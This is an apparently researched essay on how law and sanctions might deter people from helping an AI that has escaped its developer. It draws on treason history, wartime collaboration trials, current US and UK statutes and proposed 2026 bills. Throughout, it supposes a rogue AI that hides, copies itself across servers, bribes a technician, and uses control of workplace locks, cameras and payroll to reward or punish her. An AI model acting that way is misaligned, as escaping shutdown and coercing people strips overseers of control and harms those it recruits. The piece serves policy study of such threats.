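A Norwegian who joined the collaborating party in 1940, when Germany seemed to have won, could still face a court in 1945, after Germany's defeat. The threat of punishment probably deterred some collaboration even when Germany's chances looked best, because people could imagine Germany losing later. If an AI won a lasting victory, no court would ever try its helpers, so a threat to punish them might lose its deterrent effect more completely if people expected such a victory.

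People could also follow the war on a map. Romania's leaders expected victory in mid-1942 but doubted it that autumn. This gradual change gave Filderman and others time to plead, and postponing the deportations until spring saved lives because Germany's prospects were much worse by then. An AI's strength would be much harder to see. Most people might give it low odds of winning until an event sharply raised their estimate, leaving a potential helper almost no time to reconsider.

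The Germans needed large numbers of police, railway workers and clerks, so even partial reluctance could slow them down. The Romanian railway company's absence from the Berlin conference, for example, had this effect. An AI that needed only a few technicians would be hindered much less if most people became reluctant to help.

Kalyvas's finding is more encouraging for humans, at least early on. A hidden AI would control no streets or police stations, and its first helpers would live where human authorities could arrest them and neighbours and employers could shun them. While that lasted, the technician would have the same reason to side with the authorities as a villager has to side with the soldiers outside his door. But an AI could gain control of a workplace without soldiers. If it ran the door locks, cameras and payroll, it could reward or punish the technician at once, while the police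 still believed that humans were in charge.

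## Why treason law follows the victor

Treason law is the harshest threat most governments can make against people who help their enemies, but only a government that survives can carry it out. Sir John Harington, a courtier and poet under Elizabeth I and James I, wrote in an epigram that treason never prospers because "if it prosper, none dare call it treason".

Harington's own family gained land and then lost it when the throne changed hands. In a letter to James's eldest son, printed in the collection *Nugae Antiquae*, he quotes the couplet as the work of "a poet", although Bodleian Libraries' index entry *Treason doth never prosper what's the reason* attributes it to Harington. The letter also describes his ancestor Sir James Harington, who had helped to capture Henry VI and received land from the House of York as a reward. After the Battle of Bosworth in 1485, the other side held the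 throne and the family forfeited 25 manors.

### Traitors at Bosworth

The *Treason Act 1351*, the basis of English treason law and still partly in force, makes it treason to plot the king's death, to make war against "our Lord the King in his Realm", or to give the king's enemies "Aid and Comfort". The Act does not define who counts as the king when two men claim the crown.

When the armies met at Bosworth on 22 August 1485, Richard III had been king for two years, and Henry Tudor was an invader trying to replace him. On any ordinary reading of the Act, the men fighting for Henry were the traitors. But Henry won and dated his reign from 21 August, the day before the battle, so that everyone who had fought for Richard had made war on the king. In November his first Parliament condemned Richard and 28 supporters through an act of attainder, a statute that convicts named people without a trial.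 The Tudor Society's *7 November 1485 Richard III and supporters attainted* gives a list from the chronicler Holinshed that includes a James Harrington. Henry later pardoned several of the men and gave back their lands.

Richard had made his own threat before the battle. According to the Crowland Chronicle, a contemporary account included in Dickinson and Curry's *Bosworth Primary Source Transcripts/Translations*, he warned every man with an inheritance in England that anyone who stayed away would lose his goods, possessions and life once the king had won. Richard could carry out this threat only if he won, and it didn't get him the army he needed. The Earl of Northumberland brought a large force that never fought, and many of the northerners Richard trusted most fled before they reached the enemy.

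Richard could also impose a penalty before the battle was over. Lord Stanley, whose wife was Henry's mother, had left his son at court as a hostage, and as the enemy advanced Richard ordered the son beheaded. According to the chronicle, the men who received the order thought the battle mattered more than killing one prisoner, so they let him go. They may also have wondered what the Stanleys would do to them if Henry won. Even a punishment imposed before the outcome is known has to be carried out by people who have their own estimates of who will win.

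Even paying in advance did not get Richard the support he wanted. Jean Molinet, a chronicler at the Burgundian court, wrote that the king gave the Welshman Rhys ap Thomas 700 pounds to raise troops against the invasion, but that Rhys and his allies supported it instead.

### A promise to the loser's soldiers

Henry's supporters could see that a rival might one day do to them what Henry had done to Richard's men. In the summer of 1495 Perkin Warbeck, who claimed to be a son of Edward IV, tried to land in Kent with foreign help. Later that year Parliament passed *The Act 11 Hen. 7 1495*. Under it, neither Parliament nor any court could take a person's life, land or goods for faithfully serving the king "for the tyme beyng" in his wars, whether at his side or elsewhere on his orders. According to its preamble, subjects had a duty to fight for their king, so it was against reason and good conscience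 to punish them when the battle went against him. A proviso withdrew the protection from anyone who later abandoned his allegiance.

In the technician's rule, a rival's threat against the king's men corresponds to T, the harm to holdouts. When T was as bad as life in prison, it cut her threshold from 0.83 to 0.31. A law that reliably protected holdouts would return the threshold to 0.83, but if she gave the law only an even chance of holding after an AI victory, the threshold would be 0.45. So a protective law helps her only to the extent that she expects the victor to obey it.

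Lawyers have long disagreed about what the Act covers. Francis Bacon, writing in the 1620s, thought it put a king in fact (de facto) on the same footing as a king by right (de jure). But Cannon, in *De facto Act*, doubts that it draws this distinction, and neither term appears in the Act. Its phrase "for the time being" could mean whoever is king when the war comes.

*Allegiance and The Usurper* (1967) traces a related dispute, over the 1351 Act, to Sir Edward Coke, the most influential lawyer of the early seventeenth century. Coke held that a subject can commit treason only against the king in possession of the crown, and that the Act does not protect a rightful king who has lost it. On this view, someone who helped an exiled king return would be a traitor until the return succeeded. Most later writers repeated Coke's view, but William Blackstone had doubts. He thought the law excused people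 for obeying a usurper but did not require them to fight the rightful king on the usurper's behalf. Lumby, a Victorian editor of Bacon, went further than Coke and read the 1495 Act as a pardon granted in advance to successful rebels.

The Act's drafters also tried to bind later Parliaments by declaring any future statute contrary to it "utterly voide". But a rival who defeated Henry would have called his own Parliament, as Henry did 11 weeks after Bosworth, and its members could have repealed the Act or ignored it. For this reason, Cannon doubts that the Act comforted anyone.

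A statute could become unreliable even without a change of dynasty. Richard Empson and Edmund Dudley, two of Henry VII's ministers, used another Act of the same year to prosecute people without a grand jury. After Henry died, his son's government put both men to death. The printed record of Sir Henry Vane's 1662 trial cites their case with approval, as proof that an unjust statute protects nobody, though Vane himself could have used a statute's protection.

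### Sir Henry Vane's defence

The victors of the English Civil War executed Charles I in January 1649 and set up a republic, the Commonwealth. They made it treason to declare that his son was the rightful king. The National Archives notes that these laws protected the king's killers only as long as they held power. The son returned as Charles II in 1660 and pardoned most people, but not the men involved in his father's death. His government dug up Oliver Cromwell's body, hanged it in chains and cut off its head.

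Vane had not approved the king's execution, but he had sat on the Commonwealth's Council of State and managed money for its navy. Parliament excluded him from the pardon. *The Trial of Sir Henry Vane, Kt*, which his sympathisers printed in 1662, is openly biased towards him but includes the prosecution's arguments.

The Attorney General treated 30 January 1649, the day Charles I died, as the first day of Charles II's reign, and charged Vane only with acts since then. Charles II did not govern England until 1660, so this turned eleven years of public administration into potential treason. The first evidence was a warrant for naval stores that bore Vane's signature and the date 30 January 1649. Vane called it a forgery.

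Citing Coke, Vane argued that only a king in possession can be the victim of treason, and that everyone knew Charles II had not been in possession. The courts had sat in another name, and even the king's friends had sued and been sued under it. The Solicitor General, Finch, replied that on this view rebels who deposed a king could never be tried, "because they prevailed". Justice Twisden then held that Charles had been king de facto from the instant his father died. The court could therefore convict Vane without rejecting Coke's rule, because it treated the exiled king as if he had been on the throne all along. When Vane came back for sentencing, the judges still would not admit that the king had ever been out of possession, though Vane pointed out that they had charged him with keeping the king out.

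Vane based a written plea on the Act of 1495, but the judges refused to hear it. He described a subject caught between two claimants to the throne. The king in fact would hang him for loyalty to the king by right, and the king by right would execute him for obeying the king in fact. Vane argued that the Act was passed to free people from this trap. The Act refers to a king, and the Commonwealth had none, but Vane replied that the Commonwealth had made war, coined money and held the power of life and death, so its servants deserved the same protection.

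Vane also argued that the court's view made almost everyone in England a traitor, saved only by a pardon. If people had known this before 1660, he said, they might have resisted the king's return. Charles had earlier agreed to a request from both Houses of Parliament to spare Vane's life if a court condemned him, but Vane was beheaded on 14 June.

Finch's reply has some force, because if success were a complete defence, the most dangerous rebels would have the least to fear from the law. But Vane was right that the court's answer gave ordinary people no safe course while the outcome was undecided. The 1495 Act offered them one, but it did not protect the first prominent defendant who needed it after serving the losing side.

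### Protection and obedience

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan*, published in 1651 when the Commonwealth was two years old, that people accept a ruler in order to be safe, so they owe him obedience only as long as he has the power to protect them. In his conclusion, he says that an ordinary subject of a defeated king may submit to the conqueror once his means of living lie within the enemy's guards and garrisons. A soldier may not do so while his own side keeps an army in the field and supplies him.

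Hobbes's test depends on who protects a person now, and a forecast doesn't change that. If police still answer the technician's calls and courts still enforce her contracts, she owes the government obedience even if she thinks the AI has a 99 percent chance of winning. Anyone who accepts this argument has a reason to refuse to help the AI, and that reason doesn't weaken as the AI's odds improve. Most opportunists presumably won't accept it. But once an AI controlled the place where she lived, Hobbes would release her from her duty to the old government, which could no longer reach her anyway.

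In the twentieth century some judges made success an explicit legal test. In October 1958 Pakistan's president, Iskander Mirza, abolished the constitution and imposed martial law. Within three weeks the Supreme Court, under Chief Justice Muhammad Munir, decided in *State v. Dosso* that a revolution becomes lawful if the new rulers can make people conform to the new order. If the attempt fails, Munir wrote, the old constitution applies and the organisers are guilty of treason. General Ayub Khan deposed Mirza on the night of the decision. In 1972, after a later military ruler, Yahya Khan, had fallen from power, the court overruled *Dosso* and called him a usurper.

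In Rhodesia, courts disagreed about whether a new government was lawful while the contest for power was still going on. In 1965 Ian Smith's white-minority government declared independence from Britain and kept Daniel Madzimbamuto in detention, which his wife challenged in court. Early in 1968 Rhodesia's appeal judges let the government go on detaining people because it was in effective control. In July the Privy Council in London, then the colony's highest court, disagreed. It held that a usurping government isn't lawful while the rightful one is still trying to regain control, as Britain was. In September the Rhodesian judges refused to follow that ruling and recognised Smith's government as lawful.

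Under the test that the judges in London applied, the old law would keep binding people for as long as human governments were seriously fighting back against an AI. Those judges were in no danger from Smith, but the judges in Rhodesia worked in courts that his government paid for and controlled, and two of them resigned that year. Judges in a place that an AI had taken would face a similar choice about whether to stay in their jobs.

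### Trials before the war ended

A government can punish collaborators while the contest continues, and any such punishment adds to the technician's immediate cost, C.

Britain could punish people for helping the enemy during the Second World War because its courts were still working. The Treachery Act of May 1940 made death the only sentence for helping the enemy's operations, and the government executed fewer than 20 people under it. One was Duncan Scott-Ford, a merchant seaman who sold information about ship movements to German agents in Lisbon. They paid him about 18 pounds, and he was hoping for more. Britain hanged him in November 1942, two and a half years before the war in Europe ended. Such trials also required an intelligence service that could catch offenders and prisons that no invader had overrun. Much of the evidence was secret and the hearings were closed, so the public could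 not check the verdicts at the time.

The Soviet Union held trials in places it had just retaken. In Krasnodar in July 1943, five months after the Red Army returned to the city, a military tribunal tried eleven Soviet citizens who had served with a German killing unit. It sentenced three to 20 years and eight to death, and the eight were hanged in front of a huge crowd. People still under German rule could learn from the trial what might happen to collaborators, and had evidence that the threat was real. But Soviet procedure relied heavily on confessions, and the suspicion that officials showed in Rostov could easily fall on innocent people too.

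The Free French had a narrower base, in North Africa. Pierre Pucheu, a former Vichy interior minister, decided that Germany was going to lose and came to Morocco in 1943 with the permission of General Giraud, one of the two French leaders there. Giraud's rivals soon had more power than he did. The authorities arrested Pucheu, tried him before a military court in Algiers and shot him in March 1944, while Germans still occupied Paris. Most of the documents and witnesses were in occupied France, so neither side could make its full case. His execution also warned other Vichy officials that changing sides might not save them, which is a problem for any government that wants its enemy's helpers to defect.

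### Decrees from exile

Governments that had lost all their territory could not hold trials at home, so they announced penalties to be imposed later. From 1941 the Norwegian government in London issued decrees that made it a crime to belong to Nasjonal Samling, the collaborating party. The Belgian government in London widened its laws on helping the enemy in December 1942, and the Dutch government did something similar a year later, restoring the death penalty for the worst cases. The BBC and illegal newspapers reported such warnings to people in the occupied countries.

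A government in exile needs little more than a few lawyers and a radio station to publish a decree. The decree makes the threat of punishment more definite and might raise the chance of conviction, d, but the punishment still depends on the exiles returning. In Norway, the party kept growing for about two years after the first decrees. Nobody knows how many members had heard of them, or how much larger the party would have been without them.

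After the war Norway punished roughly 46,000 people, many of them with fines and loss of rights, and executed 25 Norwegians. Its government in exile had issued decrees against collaboration during the war, so the courts could answer party members who argued that joining had been legal, though the answer was weaker for those who had joined in 1940. Denmark had no government in exile, and its parliament passed the main law against collaborators in June 1945. The law restored the death penalty and applied it to acts from years before, and Denmark executed 46 people under it.

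Decrees written abroad could also be too broad. Belgium's definition of economic collaboration covered so many employers and traders who had kept working under occupation that legislators narrowed it after liberation. A law against helping an AI could have the same fault if its drafters did not know which jobs people would have to keep doing to live.

### Poland's underground courts

The Polish resistance punished collaborators inside occupied territory. In 1940 the government in exile authorised secret courts in Poland, and the underground reorganised them over the next two years into special military and civil courts. The resistance's intelligence officers gathered evidence and a prosecutor presented it, usually to three judges. The accused was normally absent and often didn't know about the case. The judges could acquit, impose death, or, if the evidence was too weak, leave the case for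 an ordinary court after the war. Once a senior officer or official had confirmed a death sentence, a small armed team carried it out. The underground press and wall posters announced many of the executions so that others would know the reason.

*Collaboration in a "Land without a Quisling"* (Friedrich 2005) gives two estimates of the secret courts' work. The historian Leszek Gondek estimated about 5,000 cases, 3,500 death sentences and 2,500 executions. Czesław Madajczyk counted more than 10,000 people sentenced for improper behaviour towards the occupiers, which may include people given lighter punishments. The large gap between the two counts suggests that the courts could safely keep few records.

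An execution is unusual among legal penalties because no later victory can shorten or reverse it. If the technician thought death as bad as life in prison, which is 200 on her scale, a one-in-ten chance of execution before the outcome would lower her expected payoff by 20, cancelling out the reward whatever the odds. In Poland, 2,500 executions would amount to a one-in-ten risk only if about 25,000 people had done what the courts punished, and nobody knows how many had. Friedrich reports that the Polish staff of the German-run administration in central Poland grew from about 123,000 in early 1941 to about 206,000 in mid-1943, but the underground tolerated much of this work. Its leaders tried to decide which kinds of cooperation were acceptable, and saved the worst penalty for informers and others who put lives in danger.

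It is hard to tell whether the courts deterred people. Friedrich finds that Poles were much more willing to collaborate in 1939 and 1940 than after the first German defeats. The courts grew as Germany's prospects worsened, so either could explain the change. A third possible explanation is that the occupiers treated Poles so brutally that would-be collaborators had little to gain.

The courts made mistakes that they could not always correct. A defendant who never appeared could not challenge a false accusation, and Friedrich notes that people widely denounced their neighbours to the Germans, some of them for revenge. Accusations driven by the same grudges could also reach the underground's investigators. In Wilno, now Vilnius, a court condemned the writer Józef Mackiewicz for his articles in a German-controlled newspaper. Sergiusz Piasecki, the novelist assigned to kill him, had doubts and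 refused, so Mackiewicz lived to defend himself. The underground later dropped the sentence, and historians still argue about how far he had collaborated.

Carrying out a sentence could also get other people killed. In March 1941, after the underground in Warsaw shot Igo Sym, an actor who worked for the Germans, the occupiers killed about 20 hostages in reprisal. Commanders had to weigh each execution against the risk of more such killings.

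The underground needed trained lawyers, couriers and gunmen to run its courts, and a population that would mostly keep quiet about them. It also needed a government abroad whose authority most Poles accepted, so that its sentences looked like law rather than murder. It could hide the courts because the Germans had too few police to watch everybody. An AI that controlled phones and cameras might be able to watch everybody, and so find three judges meeting in a flat far more easily than the Gestapo could. While the AI was still hiding, human governments would not need secret courts, because their ordinary courts would be open and the accused could answer the charges in person.

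## Whether helping a rogue AI is a crime today

Suppose the technician knows that an AI has escaped its developer, and she gives it a colleague's password and 5,000 dollars of her employer's money. She also leaves its row of machines off the inventory. The courts are still open, so prosecutors could charge her at once. But neither American nor British law seems to contain an offence of helping an AI that has escaped human control, so they would have to find another charge that fits. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Congress had not agreed on a federal framework for AI by late July, which left the technology to state laws and general statutes.

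### Treason needs an enemy

The US Constitution limits treason to levying war against the United States or adhering to its enemies, "giving them Aid and Comfort". The penalty runs from five years in prison to death. Money and passwords are aid, so a charge of aiding an enemy would depend on whether the AI counts as an enemy.

American judges have taken "enemies" in the Constitution's treason clause to mean a foreign power. In 1863 prosecutors charged a group of men who had fitted out a schooner in San Francisco to raid Union shipping for the Confederacy. Justice Stephen Field told the jury that the term covered only subjects of a foreign power in open hostility with the United States, not Americans in rebellion. If the Confederacy, with its own army and congress, was not an enemy, an AI built by an American company and serving no foreign state probably isn't one either.

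Prosecutors have sometimes read "enemy" more loosely. In 2006 a grand jury indicted Adam Gadahn, a Californian who appeared in al-Qaeda's propaganda videos, for treason, although al-Qaeda was not a state. A drone strike killed him in 2015, so no court ruled on whether al-Qaeda counted as an enemy. Congress had authorised military force against those behind the September 2001 attacks, and a similar vote against an AI might make it an enemy. But Congress would probably not hold that vote until the AI was already dangerous, when the threat of punishment would deter people least.

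Field let the jury convict the San Francisco men of levying war because they had joined an armed rebellion. Chief Justice John Marshall had ruled in 1807 that levying war requires people to assemble to use force. An AI copying itself from server to server would not meet that requirement, because it involves no assembly of people.

Prosecutors would also need two witnesses to the same act, or a confession in open court. The Supreme Court applied this rule strictly in 1945, when it overturned Anthony Cramer's treason conviction. Two FBI agents had watched him drinking with a German saboteur in New York, but they had not seen him give the man any help. Cramer had looked after the saboteur's money, but prosecutors could not prove this by two witnesses. The technician would probably send the password with nobody watching. A server log would be strong evidence in most trials, but it would not satisfy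 the two-witness rule.

### Rebellion and conspiracy

Federal law also makes it a crime to assist a rebellion against the authority of the United States or to give it aid or comfort. The penalty is up to ten years in prison and a ban on holding federal office. This law fits the technician's case better than treason does because it doesn't require an enemy, but a court would have to decide whether a machine can rebel. Judges usually resolve serious doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, and prosecutors have hardly used this one since the Civil War.

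Seditious conspiracy, which carries up to 20 years in prison, requires two or more persons to agree to use force to overthrow the government or oppose its authority. American courts have held that someone who agrees only with a government informer has not conspired, because the informer never meant to go through with the plan. The technician's agreement with an AI has a similar defect, since an AI is not legally a person. If she and a colleague agreed to help it, they would meet the two-person requirement, but prosecutors would still have to prove that they planned to use force.

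The best-known recent convictions for seditious conspiracy also show that the punishment can depend on who holds power later. A jury convicted Stewart Rhodes, founder of the Oath Keepers militia, in November 2022 over the attack on the US Capitol, and a judge sentenced him to 18 years. Donald Trump, whose election defeat the attackers had tried to reverse, won the next election and commuted the sentence on his first day back in office, after Rhodes had served about three years.

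### Hacking, fraud and hidden machines

Ordinary crimes fit what the technician did much better. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law on hacking, punishes people who intentionally damage a computer without authorisation by sending it a program or command. The maximum sentence for a first offence is ten years in prison if the loss reaches 5,000 dollars, and life if the offender knowingly or recklessly causes a death. Passing on a password with intent to defraud is a lesser crime under the same Act.

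The technician could be guilty even though the AI would do the hacking. A general federal provision punishes anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be a crime if she or another person did it. Prosecutors use it when the person who physically acts is innocent, such as a courier who doesn't know what is in the parcel. It should also work when the go-between is software, because prosecutors don't have to show that the software committed a crime.

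If she got the 5,000 dollars by sending a false invoice over the internet, that is wire fraud, which carries a maximum sentence of 20 years. Hiding the machines could add another 20, because federal law punishes anyone who conceals a record or "tangible object" in order to obstruct a federal investigation. A server counts as a tangible object because people use it to record or preserve information. The Supreme Court set that test in 2015, when it overturned the conviction of a fisherman who had thrown undersized fish overboard.

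So the technician could go to prison for a long time without anyone having to decide what an AI is. But most of these charges depend on her having betrayed her employer. A landlord who learns that his tenant is a rogue AI and keeps renting it a warehouse owns the building and has deceived nobody. Unless prosecutors can tie the rent to some other crime, he may have broken no law. The same goes for someone who sends an escaped AI her own savings. A new offence would add most by covering people like these, because an AI that wanted loyal helpers at low risk would do well to look for them.

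### Terrorist lists

The law on supporting terrorists applies even to people who use only their own property. Anyone who knowingly gives money, lodging, equipment or expert advice to a foreign terrorist organisation listed by the Secretary of State faces up to 20 years in prison, or life if someone dies as a result. The list is public, so everyone can know that helping a group is a crime from the day the group is listed. At trial, prosecutors don't have to prove that the group belongs on the list, and the defendant can't dispute it.

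The Secretary of State could not simply add an escaped AI to the list of foreign terrorist organisations, because a model built in California and running on servers in nine countries is not clearly foreign or an organisation. A listing also has to identify its target. An AI could alter its code, split into versions and take new names, and its helpers could then claim they didn't know they were dealing with the listed system. Blacklists that cut people off from jobs and banking raise related problems, but they can be applied without a criminal trial.

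A related offence applies even if the recipient isn't listed. It carries up to 15 years for giving support while knowing that someone will use it to commit one of many specified crimes, including some serious computer attacks. This is probably the closest American law comes to an offence of aiding a rogue AI, but the support must go towards a crime, and a defence lawyer would argue that an AI acting alone can't commit one.

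### British law

Much of this also applies in Britain. The Treason Act 1351 refers to the king's enemies, which lawyers have traditionally taken to mean foreign powers at war with him. The National Security Act 2023 modernised the law on spying and sabotage, and sabotage now carries up to life in prison. But prosecutors must show that the defendant acted for a foreign power or meant to benefit one, and the Act defines a foreign power in terms of states, governments and ruling parties.

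In 2024 Dylan Earl, a young Englishman in contact with a Telegram account linked to Russia's Wagner mercenary group, organised the burning of a London warehouse that held supplies for Ukraine. He pleaded guilty to arson and to an offence under the National Security Act 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 17 years in prison. If an AI with no state behind it had been running the account, he would still have been guilty of arson, but the national security charge would have failed.

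The technician would face charges under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which punishes unauthorised acts that cause or risk serious damage with up to 14 years in prison, or life in the most serious cases. Taking her employer's money would be fraud by abuse of position, which carries up to ten years. British terrorism law also makes it a crime to give money for the purposes of terrorism, even if the government hasn't banned the recipient. But terrorism has to be meant to advance a political, religious, racial or ideological cause, and an AI seeking more computing power may not have one.

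### The 2026 bills

After the summer's incidents, members of Congress proposed several new laws. Three of them deal most directly with AI systems that escape control.

| Bill | Sponsors | Who would have duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu and Moran | Companies with large revenue from the most expensive models | Fines of $20 million a day |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Gottheimer and Lawler | Federal agencies and their contractors | None announced |
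| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders and Casar | Anyone who develops or deploys advanced AI | 20 years in prison |

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. The bill would apply only to companies that earned at least 500 million dollars in the previous year from AI they offer to others, and only to models that took more than 100 million dollars' worth of computing power to develop. These companies would have to be able to shut the models down at any time, and to report dangerous incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could order a shutdown after a serious incident. A company could be fined 2 million dollars a day for failing to maintain the ability to shut a model down, and 20 million for defying an order. The bill would create no crimes and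 no duties for individuals.

The law could still make the technician easier to catch. Companies must report interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, whoever is responsible. If her employer is the AI's developer, it could also be fined because of what she hid, which gives it a reason to watch its staff.

The Stop Rogue AI Act is milder. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced it on 9 September, according to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026). It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to write standards for finding every agent on a network, checking who built it and cutting off its access. *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Office of Rep. Mike Lawler, 2026), a reprinted Axios article, adds that the agency would have a year to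 write the standards and that most organisations would not have to follow them. The sponsors' accounts mention no new offence. But federal contractors would have to keep a continuous inventory of agents, which is the record the technician is falsifying. Lying to the federal government in such a record could already bring five years in prison.

Only the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September, threatens individuals with prison. It would permanently ban superintelligence, defined as AI that exceeds human abilities "across most domains" or could destroy or disempower humanity (Common Dreams, *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*). It would ban "precursor characteristics" too, such as an AI's ability to deceive humans or modify its own functions (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed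 by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). It would also pause the development of other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules.

The bill described in the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, would apply the 20-year maximum to anyone who attempts to violate or circumvent its bans and pauses. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which normally means dissolution. The sponsors plainly had developers in mind, but a prosecutor might argue that the technician is deploying a banned system by keeping it running, or circumventing the ban by hiding it from officials whose job is to destroy it. Sending the AI money looks much less like deployment. A court might also have to decide whether this AI could disempower humanity, which would be hard to prove before it had tried.

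None of the three had become law by late September. Rep. Ted Lieu has pressed for passage in 2026 (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026), and ten House members from both parties have asked their leaders to speed up AI bills (ExecutiveGov, *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). The Sanders bill is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), and Trump has opposed sweeping federal oversight. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 lapses.

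In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the campaign group ControlAI drew up. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, it would ban developing systems that could neutralise human authorities and back the ban with new offences punishable by fines or prison. This bill too is aimed at developers, and private members' bills of this kind very rarely become law.

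### What a new offence would need

A legislature would have to pass a law against helping a rogue AI before anyone helped one. The US Constitution forbids punishing people for acts that were legal when they did them. Denmark punished people for such acts after 1945, but a punishment that nobody has threatened yet can't deter anyone. A parliament in the middle of a takeover attempt might also be too frightened or divided to agree on the wording.

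The offence should cover attempts as well as successful help. If prosecutors had to wait until the AI had benefited, it would be stronger by the time they brought charges. Attempt liability also lets police pose as the AI and charge anyone who tries to help. American investigators have often done this in terrorism cases by posing as recruiters. Suppose arrest would leave the technician worse off by 50, counting prison time and a lost career, whoever won, and a genuine offer is worth at most 20 to her. If she thinks more than about 29 percent of such offers come from the police, she refuses whatever the AI's chance of winning. Police would have to avoid entrapment, which means talking someone into a crime she was not already inclined to commit.

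Speed matters for the same reason. A jury convicted Rhodes more than ten months after his arrest, and a judge sentenced him six months later. A case with few elements to prove would move faster, and a judge who thought the technician likely to flee or to help the AI again could hold her until trial. Those months in custody would add to the immediate consequences she faces, though some defendants held this way would turn out to be innocent.

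A higher chance of conviction would matter more than a longer maximum sentence, and a clear offence that juries understand could raise that chance. If it raised a potential helper's chance of conviction from 50 to 80 percent, a 20-year sentence that she rated at 120 on her scale would deter her about as much as a 50 percent chance of life in prison.

The hardest part of writing a law against helping a rogue AI is defining "rogue AI". The Kill Switch Act uses the term "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. This definition is reasonable for deciding what companies must report, but it would be far too broad for a crime, because it could cover a customer-service bot that starts giving unauthorised refunds.

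Drafters could instead tie the crime to a public shutdown order against a named system, much as the terrorism law depends on a list. A person would be guilty if she knew of the order and, to help the system escape it, hid the system or gave it money, credentials, machines or physical access. People would then know what was forbidden. But the government can issue an order only after finding the AI, and the AI would approach its first helpers while still hidden. To reach them, the law would have to cover anyone who helps a system knowing that it is running without permission from anyone entitled to run it and is evading attempts to stop it. That knowledge is harder to prove, and an honest person could more easily misjudge the situation. A legislature could use both versions, with a lower maximum sentence where there was no order.

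### Who else the law might catch

James Madison, defending the Constitution's narrow definition of treason in 1788, warned that factions had often used "new-fangled and artificial treasons" against each other. An offence of helping a rogue AI could be misused in the same way, since governments would decide which systems counted as rogue. They can already act quickly against a particular model. In June 2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, which led the company to suspend access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month. If helping those models had been a felony while the controls were in place, some of their users would have had reason to fear prosecution.

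Laws against supporting dangerous groups have also applied to people who only talked. In 1951 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of American Communist leaders for conspiring to teach and advocate the violent overthrow of the government. It later protected advocacy unless the speaker intends to incite imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. But in 2010 it allowed the government to forbid training listed groups in peaceful ways of settling disputes, as long as people could still speak independently. Britain banned the protest group Palestine Action in July 2025, and police arrested more than a thousand people for showing support for it, many just for holding signs.

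People who think AIs might deserve moral consideration could easily end up in the same position, for example by campaigning against deleting an escaped system or publishing a plea it had written. Researchers could be at risk too. The Kill Switch Act exempts tests in a "controlled environment", but that might not cover the AISI runs in which agents acted on the live internet. Safety researchers who feared prosecution might run fewer realistic tests or keep quiet about what went wrong.

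Much of this danger comes from vague wording, and drafters can reduce it. If the offence covers only money, credentials, machines, access and concealment, then campaigning and publishing are legal even when the AI asked for them. If it requires intent to help the system escape control, it excludes AISI's staff, who wanted the opposite, and anyone the AI deceived. The ordinary defence of duress may protect someone the AI threatened.

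An advocate who smuggles out a copy of an AI to save it from deletion intends exactly what the law forbids, and her copy could do as much harm as one released for pay. A government could make her act less necessary by preserving the AIs it orders shut down. Under the Kill Switch Act, a company that receives a shutdown order must preserve the model's weights, the stored numbers that make up the trained system. Switching an AI off would therefore not destroy it, and people could argue in court about its future. The Sanders bill would have officials supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, which would leave its sympathisers without that option.

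Even a narrowly worded law depends on officials applying it well. Under the Kill Switch Act, a company can ask the department to reconsider an order within 48 hours, and can go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but the order stays in force in the meantime. That process suits a company with lawyers, but a defendant facing prison for breaking an order against someone else's AI should be able to argue at her own trial that the order was unjustified. People accused of supporting a listed terrorist group cannot challenge the listing in this way. Allowing the defence would slow trials and make some convictions less certain, which would weaken the deterrent a little. But arguing that the government had named the wrong system would seldom help a real collaborator, because she knows what she is helping.

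## Blacklists and public shaming before the outcome is known

Within days, a blacklist can take away someone's customers, bank account or job without a trial, and a community can shun a person without any official decision. For the technician, these losses are part of C, the immediate cost. If C is above 20, the value she puts on the AI's promise, it deters her however likely the AI is to win, provided she would still mind the loss after an AI victory.

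### The Proclaimed List

On 17 July 1941, nearly five months before the United States entered the Second World War, President Roosevelt ordered officials to list people and firms abroad that were helping Germany or Italy. They published the first list the same day, with more than 1,800 names in Latin America. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *Proclamation of July 17, 1941* (1941), a circular to the banks in its district, sets out the rules.

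The Secretary of State drew up the list with five other officials, including the Attorney General. Without having to prove a crime, they could name anyone they deemed to be acting for or collaborating with Germany or Italy, and anyone whose purchases from the United States they thought harmful to national defence. Six agencies had to agree on every name, and an official agency had to vouch for the information, according to an April 1943 memorandum from American diplomats to Argentina, enclosed with the State Department's *The Acting Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Argentina (Armour)*. A similar American list in the First World War covered firms that officials had "reasonable cause to believe" were acting for the enemy, according to the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Diplomatic Representatives in Latin American Countries*.

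American exporters could no longer sell machine tools and other controlled goods to a listed firm without special permission. American banks had to treat the firm as German or Italian, and the Treasury had frozen German and Italian assets a month earlier. Anyone could get the list as a pamphlet with street addresses. Being left off the list did not clear a firm, so a careful exporter had reason to avoid customers who merely looked suspicious. Roosevelt warned that anyone who traded on behalf of a listed firm as a "cloak" would be added to the list at once.

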